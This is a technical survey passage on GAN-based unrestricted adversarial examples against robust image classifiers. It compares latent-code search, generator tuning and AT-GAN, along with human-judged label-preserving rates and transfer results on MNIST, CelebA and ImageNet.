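A certificate covers small pixel changes around a known image, so an attacker can get past it by changing something other than pixels. A GAN makes this fairly easy because a small change to its latent code can thicken or bend a stroke, which alters some pixels a lot but leaves the digit readable. Song and colleagues searched latent codes for images that fool certified and adversarially trained classifiers, then had people check what the images showed.

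### Searching near a known image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched latent codes, but they started from real images. They trained a generator $G$ on unlabelled images, and then a second network, the inverter $I$, to estimate the code from which $G$ would produce a given image. To attack a classifier $f$ at an image $x$, they looked for the nearest code that changes the answer:

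$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \ne f(x).$$

The basic search tries thousands of random codes close to $I(x)$ and widens the range until the classifier labels one of the resulting images differently from $x$. It needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. The changes it finds are often easy to describe. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of one 5 made a small neural network called LeNet classify it as a 3.

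Zhao and colleagues used the distance to the nearest such code to compare classifiers. Over 100 MNIST digits, the distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.71% accuracy. Neither classifier was trained against attacks, so the comparison isn't evidence about locally robust classifiers. They also ran a small pilot study with people, using 20 digits and 13 responses per question. They asked whether the altered digits looked handwritten, which isn't the same as asking which digit they showed. The answer was yes 88% of the time for the forest and 71% for LeNet. They acknowledge that they assume a small enough change to the code doesn't change the class.

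Song and colleagues attacked robust classifiers without using a starting image, and checked the labels. One reviewer still thought their paper was not original enough to accept, and pointed to two earlier attacks that used GANs. AdvGAN makes adversarial images, and the other attack generates domain names that evade filters for malicious domains. Song and colleagues reply in the published paper that AdvGAN's images are still small perturbations of real ones, and that domain names have to meet fewer constraints than images.

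### The three terms of the loss

Song and colleagues first trained a class-conditional GAN with an auxiliary classifier, a design from Odena and colleagues, without using the classifier they meant to attack. They trained the GAN on every image in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker can collect plenty of data. The target classifiers were trained only on the training images.

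After that the GAN stays fixed and only the latent code changes. The attacker picks a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the classifier should answer. The search begins at a random code $z^0$, whose $m$ numbers each come from a standard normal distribution, and gradient descent then adjusts $z$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}_0(z) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1(z) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2(z).$$

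Write $p_f(y \mid x)$ for the target classifier's confidence in label $y$, and $p_c(y \mid x)$ for the auxiliary classifier's. The three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0(z) = -\log p_f(y_t \mid G(z, y_s)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; |z_j - z^0_j| - \epsilon\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2(z) = -\log p_c(y_s \mid G(z, y_s)).$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is small when the target classifier has high confidence in the wrong class. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as a success, the attacker computes $\mathcal{L}_0$ from the confidence in whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

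The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the code near its random start. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a number that begins at 0.50 can move between 0.40 and 0.60 without penalty. In the attacks on certified classifiers, $\lambda_1$ was 100, so moving every number 0.01 beyond its unpenalized range adds 1 to the loss. That is about as much as the loss rises when the classifier's confidence in the wrong class drops from 27% to 10%. Song and colleagues included this term for variety, because without it the search might end at the same image every time for a given class. The term also makes the search quite local, since 0.1 is small compared with the typical difference of about 1 between numbers in a random code. The attack is "unrestricted" in the sense that it needs no known image, but in practice it makes a limited change to a freshly generated one. Song and colleagues explain its success by applying the linear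 argument used for pixel perturbations to the code instead.

$\mathcal{L}_2$ uses an auxiliary classifier to check that the image still shows the source class. If the auxiliary classifier still recognises that class, the image probably does show it, provided that the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesise. They set $\lambda_2$ to 100 on SVHN and CelebA, but to 0 in every MNIST attack, including those on certified classifiers, so the auxiliary classifier had no part in the MNIST searches. Only the generator's conditioning on $y_s$ and the limit on how far the code moved kept those images in the source class.

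The search runs for 100 to 500 steps, depending on the dataset. If the final image fools the target classifier, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker starts again from a new random code, repeating this until an attempt succeeds.

### Adding noise to the generated image

A second version of the attack also changes pixels directly. It replaces the generated image with

$$G(z, y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

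where $\tau$ has one adjustable number per pixel value. The function $\tanh$ returns values between −1 and 1, so no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Song and colleagues set this limit to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA, and adjusted $z$ and $\tau$ together.

An ordinary perturbation attack is a special case of this search. Suppose we replace the generator with a numbered list of test images, and the code is an image's number on the list. If $\lambda_1$ is so large that the code can't change, the search can adjust only the noise, and the result is close to PGD.

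### What people saw

The generator may fail to draw the class the attacker requested (the source class), so Song and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers vote on the label of each image. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the official label 99.6% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the source class.

Workers often disagreed on how to label the attack images. All five gave the same label to about 55% of the faces and to 40% to 50%, or slightly more, of the other kinds of images. Brown and colleagues' proposed contest requires every judge to agree, so roughly half of the images would not count under its rule.

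Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images per digit, without added noise, for each of two certified MNIST classifiers. The share of images that kept their intended label was 86.6% against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 88.8% against Kolter and Wong's. The rates were much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. Without it, the averages are 90.8% and 92.3%.

Better generators make the intended label more reliable. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar check on larger, photographic images of scenes and objects generated by StyleGAN. Three workers voted on each adversarial image, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of images with an altered style and 99.7% of images with altered noise inputs.

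### What the success rate measures

Song and colleagues describe the figures of 86.6% and 88.8% as success rates and print them beside the certified bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no perturbation attack can succeed on more than 35.0% of images against the first classifier or 5.8% against the second. The gap between 88.8% and 5.8% is large, but the two numbers measure different things.

The certified bound starts from the test images and limits the share on which an attacker could cause a mistake. The 88.8% starts from images that the classifier has already got wrong:

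$$\text{label-preserving rate} = P\big(o(x) = y_s \mid f(x) \ne y_s\big),$$

where $x$ is an image that the search returned and $o$ is the majority vote. It measures how often the generator's label is right when the classifier disagrees with it. The search discards every failed attempt, and Song and colleagues give no count of the restarts. If they had needed a thousand attempts for each image instead of one, the rate could have been exactly the same.

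This rate depends little on the attack, as ordinary test errors show. Kolter and Wong's classifier gets about 180 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong with no attacker involved. Nearly all of those images have correct official labels, so if workers could read them, they would score highly on the same measure. That high score would not mean that the classifier fails on most handwriting.

An experiment by Dunn and colleagues provides a better baseline. They generated digits with a GAN that had not been trained against Kolter and Wong's classifier, did no search, and kept the images the classifier got wrong. People gave 66% of these the intended label. For the other third or so, the generator may well have failed to produce the intended digit, so the classifier's apparent mistake may not have been one. The 88.8% is clearly higher, but the two studies used different GANs and voting procedures,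 so the search may not account for the whole difference.

The experiment shows that a classifier with certificates for 94.2% of test images misclassifies thousands of readable digits. These errors don't contradict any of the certificates, because the images lie outside the certified balls around the test images. A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper called the comparison "somewhat misleading" for this reason, and asked them to say more explicitly that it was not a fair evaluation of the defences. In the published version, they say that the attack does not break the certified defence, because it belongs to a different threat model.

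### How often the search succeeds

In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival attack that retrains the generator. For comparison, they ran Song and colleagues' search on four MNIST network designs, each trained both normally and with the PGD-based adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Their success rates for the search are below 100%, so they must have counted failed searches. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled each network.

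| MNIST network | PGD, normal training | PGD, adversarial training | Latent search, normal training | Latent search, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0% | 5.9% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| B | 100.0% | 36.2% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| C | 100.0% | 9.6% | 74.2% | 87.8% |
| D | 91.7% | 81.1% | 67.7% | 44.5% |

On networks A, B and C, adversarial training greatly reduced PGD's success rate, but the latent search fooled the robust version of each network slightly more often than the normal one. The latent search fooled the robust version of network D less often than the normal one, but PGD still succeeded against that robust version 81.1% of the time, so its adversarial training hadn't worked well. For three CelebA networks, adversarial training cut PGD's success rate from 88–100% to about 11%. The latent search's success rate fell much less, from 90.6% to 89.8%, from 98.7% to 81.6% and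 from 99.2% to 90.6%.

These numbers include the failed searches, which Song and colleagues' numbers leave out. But nobody voted on these images, as people did on Song and colleagues', so some of the successes may be digits that no longer show the source class. This problem could be worse for robust networks if the search has to distort an image further to fool them. The results are good evidence that adversarial training gives little protection against this attack, but much weaker evidence that it makes a classifier easier to fool.

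The search is slow. Wang and colleagues needed at least two and a half minutes for 1,000 images against network A, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD.

Even a 100% success rate wouldn't show how much of the space of possible images a classifier gets wrong, because a search stops at the first failure it finds. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) tries to map whole regions of failure instead. It builds a statistical model of how badly the classifier does on different inputs, then uses some of its queries near the estimated edge of a failing region and others inside it. In tests on mathematical functions whose failing regions are known, it recovered more of each region than earlier methods did with the same number of queries.

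### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, this time choosing which wrong label the classifier should give each image. They generated 100 images for every pair of source and target classes. The last two columns are again label-preserving rates.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy without attack | Success of PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
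|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column has the same problem as the certified bounds because its success rates are calculated over all attacked images. A PGD attack also succeeded if it caused any mistake, while the latent search had to produce a particular one. Song and colleagues warn that the columns are not directly comparable and include PGD only to show how robust the networks are. By that measure, the SVHN network is a weak test case because pixel changes of 0.03 fool it more than half the time.

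Adding noise had no consistent effect. It raised the rate by 7.4 points on SVHN, lowered it by 4.4 on CelebA and hardly changed it on MNIST.

### Larger pixel changes as an alternative

An attacker who doesn't need to stay within a ball of radius 0.1 could use a larger one. Song and colleagues tried this with 100 steps of PGD, increasing the radius until PGD succeeded about as often as their own attack. It reached a success rate of 86.0% at a radius of 0.31 against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, and 83.5% at a radius of 0.2 against Kolter and Wong's.

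They then showed people an attack image next to a real MNIST digit and asked which was synthetic. If the two were indistinguishable, people would be right half the time.

| Classifier attacked | People spot the PGD image | People spot the latent-search image |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits are harder to spot, but people still pick them out more than three-quarters of the time. One reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper thought they also looked distorted. The same reviewer said the PGD images looked like ordinary MNIST digits on a fuzzy background, which is easy to notice on plain paper but might be much less visible in a colour photograph. A test on CIFAR-10 would have been more informative.

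The objection seems right, and it matters for what counts as an unrestricted adversarial input. A digit on a fuzzy background is still readable. Even the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST differ by 0.76 in $\ell_\infty$, so a change of 0.31 is far too small to turn one into the other. If the oracle accepts anything recognisable, as Dunn and colleagues' does, large-epsilon PGD already produces unrestricted adversarial inputs against these two classifiers, and much faster than the GAN search. The GAN has a clearer advantage when someone may inspect the images, or when the defender has trained against large pixel changes, as with Madry and colleagues' MNIST network.

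### Do the same images fool other classifiers?

If the generated digits were simply hard to read, other classifiers should fail on them too. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the images they had made against Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, using only those whose labels the workers had confirmed. The table shows how many each classifier got right.

| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Attack images | Attack images with noise up to 0.3 |
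|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' network (the target) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same architecture, normal training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, normal training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues emphasise that the images transfer moderately well, so they could threaten a classifier whose details the attacker doesn't know. However, in the second row, a network with the same architecture as the target but no adversarial training classifies 95.1% of the digits correctly. Most of the target's failures on these images are therefore specific to that network and have little to do with its architecture or the difficulty of the digits.

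These results don't establish that adversarial training causes the errors. The target scores 0% because the search selected images that it misclassifies, and a normally trained target would also score 0% on images selected to fool it. Checking whether adversarial training plays a role would require attacking the normally trained network and testing the robust one on the resulting images, but the table does not include that test. The certified classifiers lose far more accuracy than the others (18.7 and 13.9 points, against 4.4 to 6.6), but they were also less accurate before the attack.

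Results for the noisy images are harder to interpret because noise of up to 0.3 is itself a strong perturbation. When Song and colleagues add it, both normally trained networks lose a further 17 to 19 points, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet loses 9. Kolter and Wong's classifier, which is certified only for perturbations of up to 0.1, loses another 21. Part of this transfer probably comes from the ordinary weakness to pixel changes that adversarial training reduces.

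Wang and colleagues tested whether images that fool one MNIST network also fool a second with a different design. PGD images fooled the second network 97.5% of the time when it had normal training and 4.1% of the time when it had PGD-based adversarial training. For images from Song and colleagues' search, the figures were 23.8% and 20.1%. Adversarial training thus stopped nearly all the transfer of pixel perturbations but very little of the transfer of generated digits. On CelebA, the generated faces fooled the adversarially trained network more often than the normally trained one, at 38.8% against 9.6%. Nobody checked the labels, so people might also put some of these faces in the other class.

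### The same idea on ImageNet

Song and colleagues' datasets were small and simple, and a reviewer doubted that the method would extend to ImageNet, because GANs had trouble generating large, complex images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) later searched the latent codes of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, for images that robust classifiers disagree on. They used four networks adversarially trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

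The search takes two of the networks at a time and assigns each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". It looks for an image that each network classifies with high confidence as its assigned class. It varies 128 latent numbers and two numbers that blend the classes, and shrinks any code that is longer than a typical random one. An evolutionary algorithm tries 22 codes at a time and shifts towards the better ones, so the search needs no gradients.

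Because the generator blends two classes, an image has no single requested class to use as its label, and only people can decide what it shows. Sixty participants judged 1,008 images by choosing between the two classes assigned to each, with ten people judging each image. Each network agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to fool it, while the majority vote of the other participants agreed with them at least 85.0% of the time. The networks did no better than chance even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

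The average is about 50% because the two networks always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. In simulations, Reznik and colleagues found that a network whose category boundaries matched people's could still have scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four networks came close, and people agreed with each of them about equally often.

The same four networks agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of the images aimed at the other networks, which fits the pattern in Song and colleagues' transfer results. Many of the failures are specific to the network the search targeted, but the rest are more widely shared. Another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench, none of which the search had targeted, agreed with people only 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness to PGD and agreement with people.

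All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human judgment than normal training would have. Some earlier evidence suggests that it does. Reznik and colleagues describe a study by Tal Golan and colleagues that changed pixels directly to make MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks classify the same image differently. When one network was robust and the other was not, people's judgments tended to match the robust one's.

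### Training on the generated images

The reviewer who questioned the comparison with certified defences also suggested a more natural test: training a classifier on the generated images themselves. Dunn and colleagues did this with Madry and colleagues' MNIST classifier. At each of 300 training steps, they ran Song and colleagues' search against the current version of the classifier and trained it on the resulting 64 images. The attack soon stopped working. Dunn and colleagues attribute this to the fixed generator, which gives the search no other images to use once the classifier is correct on those the generator can produce from its random codes.

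## What changes when the GAN itself is trained against the classifier?

To get around the limits of a fixed generator, Dunn and colleagues built an attack that retrains the generator until ordinary random codes produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues instead keep the generator fixed and search its latent codes.

The attack needs a class-conditional GAN and a target classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. The generator receives a random code and a requested label $y$, and draws an image $\hat{x}$. If $s_c(\hat{x})$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the attack loss is

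$$a = s_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{c \ne y} s_c(\hat{x}).$$

This loss is positive when the classifier predicts $y$ and negative when it predicts another class. To get a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker instead uses $\max_{c \ne t} s_c(\hat{x}) - s_t(\hat{x})$. Training lowers the attack loss together with the ordinary GAN loss $r$, which is low when the discriminator classifies the generated images as real.

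The attack loss works as intended only if the image shows what the attacker requested. A generator that should draw a 5 could also lower $a$ by drawing a clean 3, which the classifier would correctly classify as a 3. Only the ordinary GAN loss discourages this, because the discriminator also uses the requested label.

### Why adding the two losses fails

The obvious approach is to minimise $r + a$, but Dunn and colleagues found that this cripples training. To see why, they compared the gradients of the two losses at each step by computing

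$$\frac{\nabla r \cdot \nabla a}{\|\nabla r\|\,\|\nabla a\|}.$$

The result is 1 if both losses move the generator's weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For random directions, its absolute value would rarely exceed 0.001. When training began from a randomly initialised generator, the value drifted towards −1, meaning that almost any step that made the images more misleading also made them less realistic, and vice versa.

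Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, had already trained GANs against classifiers, mainly to design patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition. They compared the gradients for realism and for fooling the classifier, shrank the longer one to the length of the shorter, and took a weighted average. This prevents one loss from dominating just because its gradient is longer, but the two gradients can still conflict. For the spectacles, they gave realism a weight of 0.25 and fooling 0.75. If both gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the average is a step of length 0.5 towards fooling the classifier, and the images become less realistic.

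### Three changes to the training

Dunn and colleagues started with a generator pretrained to draw realistic images using only the ordinary GAN loss. They reasoned that misclassified images seem to exist close to almost any image, so a search that starts among realistic images has a good chance of finding some that are both realistic and misclassified. The gradients still conflicted after pretraining, but much less.

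They also replace the sum with a product that gives little reward for making a wrong answer even more wrong. With the settings they used, the loss is

$$L = h(r)\,h(a), \qquad h(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{u} & \text{if } u \le 0, \\ 2 + u & \text{if } u > 0. \end{cases}$$

If the requested class leads by 3 points, then $a = 3$ and $h(a) = 5$. At a tie, $h(a)$ is 2. It falls to 1.05 when a wrong class leads by 3 points and to 1.002 when a wrong class leads by 6. Turning the 3-point correct lead into a tie therefore lowers $h(a)$ by 3, while doubling the wrong class's lead from 3 to 6 lowers it by less than 0.05. Once an image is clearly misclassified, making it more realistic is almost the only way left to reduce $L$.

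Even then, the attack loss tended to dominate training. The share of misclassified images quickly rose to nearly 100%, but the images looked noticeably unrealistic, and some might no longer have shown the requested digit. So Dunn and colleagues used the combined loss on only a random share of training steps (10% in the main MNIST experiments) and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Using the combined loss more often produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic.

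Tuning a generator against Kolter and Wong's classifier took 45,000 steps of 100 images each. After that, each new image takes one pass through the generator. The latent search takes 100 to 500 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks. Dunn and colleagues estimate that the tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster, but that figure excludes the tuning steps, which generate 4.5 million images. By a rough count, tuning saves computation only if an attacker wants more than about 9,000 to 45,000 images.

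### The certified targets

Dunn and colleagues attacked five MNIST classifiers that had $\ell_\infty$ certificates. One was Kolter and Wong's, and the other four were trained with MixTrain, a certified training method.

| Classifier | $\epsilon$ | Test images with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Wong | 0.1 | 94.2% |
| MixTrain A | 0.1 | 97.1% |
| MixTrain B | 0.3 | 60.1% |
| MixTrain C | 0.1 | 96.4% |
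| MixTrain D | 0.3 | 58.4% |

MixTrain A and B share a small architecture, and C and D share a larger one. Tripling $\epsilon$ reduces the number of certificates by more than a third for both architectures.

They tuned one generator for each of the ten possible wrong labels and another to cause any misclassification. Each then generated digits until it had 200 misclassified images for every requested label or 100 seconds had passed. The only combination that never appeared was a requested 0 classified as a 1.

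Because of the cost, people judged only the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier and, for comparison, those made against an ordinary network. For the four MixTrain classifiers, a "mistake" means only that the classifier disagreed with the label the attacker requested.

### What people saw

Mechanical Turk workers gave the requested label to 80% of the misclassified digits from the untargeted attack on Kolter and Wong's classifier. This label-preserving rate was 88.8% for the latent search against the same classifier. The 80% comes from 100 judgements for each combination of labels, while the 88.8% comes from majority votes among five people, which would filter out some careless answers. The rates are roughly comparable, and the difference is not good evidence that either attack is better.

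Two further experiments put the 80% in context.

| Generator | Classifier | Label-preserving rate, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to attack | Kolter and Wong | 80% |
| Tuned to attack | Ordinary network | 90% |
| Not tuned | Kolter and Wong | 66% |

When the GAN was trained against the ordinary network, people disagreed with the requested label on 10% of the misclassified digits, compared with 20% for the certified network. This would be expected if local robustness helps a little, because when small changes to a digit don't work, the generator has to distort it more, which more often turns it into something else. But the ordinary network also had a different architecture, so certified training may not explain the whole gap. The rates also cover only misclassified images, so they don't show which classifier was easier to fool. A better test would train one architecture both ways and measure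 the share of all generated images that are both readable and misclassified.

The 66% is a share of the images on which the classifier disagreed with the requested label, so it does not show how much tuning increases the number of genuine mistakes. In an invented example, an untuned generator draws the wrong digit once in 100 images, and the classifier misreads two of the other 99. The classifier then disagrees with the requested label three times, and two of those (67%) are genuine mistakes. Suppose that after tuning, the classifier disagrees with the request on all 100 images, of which 80 are readable as requested and 20 are not. The rate rises only to 80%, but there are forty times as many genuine mistakes. The generator also draws the wrong digit twenty times as often. Dunn and colleagues did find that misclassified images were vastly rarer without tuning. For targeted attacks, tuning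 raised the label-preserving rate from 58% to 80%.

The same problem affects their comparison with Sharif and colleagues, who trained a separate generator for each digit against an ordinary MNIST network with 99.48% accuracy. The generators produced 600,000 images, and the network misclassified 8.34% of them. Sharif and colleagues then ranked the misclassified images by multiplying the discriminator's estimate that an image was real by the network's confidence in the correct digit, and kept the top 10%, or 5,004 images. Dunn and colleagues describe these results as a success rate of 8.34%, or 0.83% after filtering, and contrast them with their own 80%. But the 8.34% is a share of all generated images, while the 80% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. The 0.83% doesn't measure readability either, because the filter would have kept a tenth of the misclassified images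 however many were readable.

### How new and how realistic the digits are

A generator that memorised training images and added small perturbations would not be an unrestricted attack. Dunn and colleagues compared ten digits with the training set, and their measurements rule this out for those ten. The nearest training image was 0.838 away in $\ell_\infty$ and differed in 508 of the 784 pixels, whereas attacks that limit the number of changed pixels usually alter fewer than 40.

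A new sample of normal handwriting would also lie far outside the ball, just as a digit shifted by one pixel does, so these distances don't mean that the generated digits are strange. Sharif and colleagues measured an average $\ell_2$ distance of 9.25 between two MNIST training images of the same digit. The closest match for the ten generated digits was at 3.28. In Sharif and colleagues' own attack, two generated images of the same digit were 8.34 apart on average, so the generators weren't just repeating a few successful drawings.

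To test realism, Dunn and colleagues showed workers nine real digits and one generated one, and paid them a bonus for correctly picking out the generated digit. If the images had been perfectly realistic, workers would have missed the generated one 90% of the time. They missed it 50% of the time for the attack on Kolter and Wong's classifier and 60% for the attack on the ordinary network. The figure for misclassified digits from the untuned generator was 53%, so the tuning did little to reduce realism.

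Choosing between two images, workers picked the wrong one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the latent search against the same classifier. If the generated images were perfectly realistic, the figure would be 50%. Neither attack produces digits that would reliably pass for real handwriting, but Dunn and colleagues use a wider rule, under which an image only has to be recognisable.

### Whether classifiers share the same mistakes

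Dunn and colleagues also generated about 20,000 untargeted images against each classifier and tested the other classifiers on them. The table shows the percentage of these images that each of the others misclassified, judged by the requested label.

| Images made against | Kolter and Wong | MixTrain A | MixTrain B | MixTrain C | MixTrain D | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Wong | – | 20.2 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 60.7 | 16.8 |
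| MixTrain A | 19.5 | – | 14.1 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| MixTrain B | 5.2 | 4.8 | – | 1.6 | 57.8 | 2.6 |
| MixTrain C | 25.8 | 47.6 | 13.9 | – | 67.8 | 12.1 |
| MixTrain D | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 | – | 1.7 |
| Ordinary network | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 48.0 | – |

MixTrain D misclassifies about half or more of the images whichever classifier they were made to fool, so it probably handles generated digits badly in general. Most images transfer poorly to the other classifiers. For example, images made against the ordinary network hardly ever fool Kolter and Wong's classifier or MixTrain A, B and C.

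The ordinary network does surprisingly well on images made against certified classifiers, with the lowest or second-lowest error rate in each of those five rows. This suggests that certified classifiers share some mistakes that an ordinary network doesn't make, although the evidence comes from only one small ordinary network. Dunn and colleagues conclude only that transfer seems to depend more on the particular networks than on the attack.

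The requested labels are also an imperfect standard here. MixTrain C's output matched the requested label on 91% of the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier, but people agreed with that label on only 80% of the images they judged from the same attack. So some of MixTrain C's "correct" answers may be wrong by human judgement.

### Training the classifier on the attack

The strongest argument for tuning the generator is that the attack can respond when the classifier changes. Dunn and colleagues tested this with the MNIST architecture that Madry and colleagues used, in repeated rounds:

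1. Reset the generator to its pretrained state and tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, using the attack loss on 40% of them.
2. Draw 80,000 attack images and add them to those from earlier rounds, with the requested labels as the correct answers.
3. Train the classifier on the whole collection 30 times over, which brings its accuracy on the collection to almost 100%.

In the first few rounds, the share of generated images that fooled the classifier rose above 80% each time the generator was allowed to adapt. The result was much the same after thirty rounds and about 2.4 million attack images. The classifier had learned to handle the earlier images, but the retuned generator produced new ones that fooled it. The latent search, which kept the generator fixed, had soon stopped working.

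The contrast shows the value of an adaptive attack, but the 80% is uncertain because nobody voted on these images. The generator also used the attack loss four times as often as in the human study, which favours fooling the classifier over realism. More than a fifth of the images may therefore have shown something other than the requested digit. A classifier that correctly identified such an image would still count as fooled. The wrong labels would also go into the next round of training, at least 16,000 per round if no more than 80% of the images matched their labels.

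The defence was also coarser than ordinary adversarial training, which makes a new attack for every batch. The classifier trained against a fixed collection of attacks, and then it was frozen while the generator had 5,000 steps to adapt. The experiment shows that a classifier trained this way remains vulnerable once the generator adapts to it, but it doesn't rule out that updating both together would work better.

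### The ImageNet result

Dunn and colleagues also tuned BigGAN against ResNet-152 and fooled it more than 99% of the time within 40 steps, compared with the roughly 100,000 steps needed to train BigGAN from scratch. Causing a particular wrong label was harder, and it typically took around 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received that label. ResNet-152 is an ordinary classifier that pixel perturbations would also fool, so this result doesn't concern locally robust models, but it shows that the method can work with large colour images.

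Image quality fell sharply. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied generated images are, typically dropped from 70 to 12, roughly the level of the best GANs of mid-2017. Dunn and colleagues speculate that longer tuning would recover some of the lost realism. Later attacks have also used other kinds of generator. For example, *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, by Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, uses score-based models, which are closely related to diffusion models.

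### AT-GAN and the dispute over "unrestricted"

Wang and colleagues proposed AT-GAN independently in the same year. It also starts from a pretrained, class-conditional generator and trains a copy of it to fool a fixed classifier. The difference lies in how the copy stays realistic. AT-GAN has no discriminator at this stage. It compares the copy's image with the one that the original generator $G_0$ draws from the same code and label, and minimises

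$$\alpha\,\|G_0(z,y) + P - G(z,y)\|_2 + \beta\,H(f(G(z,y)), y_t).$$

The first term grows as the new image moves away from the original with limited random noise $P$ added. The second term is small when the classifier $f$ is highly confident in the wrong label $y_t$. On MNIST, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1.

Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on the networks they had used to evaluate the latent search, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. The table gives the percentage of generated images that fooled each network after normal training and after PGD-based adversarial training.

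| Dataset and networks | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: A, B, C, D | 98.7, 99.5, 99.3, 99.9 | 91.4, 95.6, 90.0, 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST: A, B, C, D | 96.1, 98.5, 98.0, 99.9 | 93.5, 91.6, 91.6, 93.1 |
| CelebA: CNN, VGG, ResNet | 97.5, 97.1, 98.4 | 99.6, 97.8, 98.5 |

Adversarial training lowered AT-GAN's success by at most 9.3 points on the digits and 6.9 on the clothing, and didn't lower it at all on the faces. The same training protected most of these networks well against PGD. AT-GAN also beat the latent search on every adversarially trained network.

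These rates cover all generated images, but they assume that every image still shows the requested class, which Dunn and colleagues call unlikely. Wang and colleagues mark a few of their sample images as unrealistic. As an indirect check, they plotted 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images using t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a flat map. The classes stayed about as separate as they do for real test images, whereas the classes mixed for the other attacks. This suggests that many AT-GAN images still resemble their requested class, but the check can't replace asking people what they see.

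The two groups also disagree about which attacks count as unrestricted. Wang and colleagues object that the latent search stays near a random starting code, and describe AT-GAN as truly unrestricted because it can use any code. Dunn and colleagues answer that AT-GAN's distance term keeps its images close to what the original generator would have produced, but doesn't guarantee that they stay inside any particular ball. On this view, AT-GAN loses much of the freedom of an unrestricted attack without gaining the clear limit of a perturbation attack.

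The definition of an unrestricted adversarial input covers all three attacks, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker found the image. Dunn and colleagues' objection still matters for locally robust classifiers. If such a classifier is correct and stable around the original generated digit, AT-GAN has to move outside that stable region, and its loss penalises every step away from the original. An attack with a discriminator can change a digit's whole shape without extra penalty, as long as the result looks real.

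Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that AT-GAN's images follow nearly the same distribution as the original generator's if each image is close enough to the corresponding image from the original generator. But they treat a small distance between images as a small difference between probabilities. If one generator's images always have one pixel slightly darker than the other's, the two generators may never produce the same image, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the proof uses to compare the distributions, can then be infinite.

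Some of the results suggest that AT-GAN depends partly on something like pixel perturbation. In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that the attack digits differ from the originals mainly in the background, because of the added noise. Their transfer tests also suggest this dependence. MNIST images made against one network fooled a second network 65.3% of the time after normal training, but only 17.2% after adversarial training. On CelebA, the rate fell from 63.7% to 17.6%. By contrast, adversarial training barely changed the rate for the latent search on MNIST. Adversarial training therefore prevents many of AT-GAN's images from fooling a second network, though it hardly protects a network that AT-GAN attacks directly.

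## Does robustness to pixel changes carry over to changes of shape, colour and texture made by a generator?

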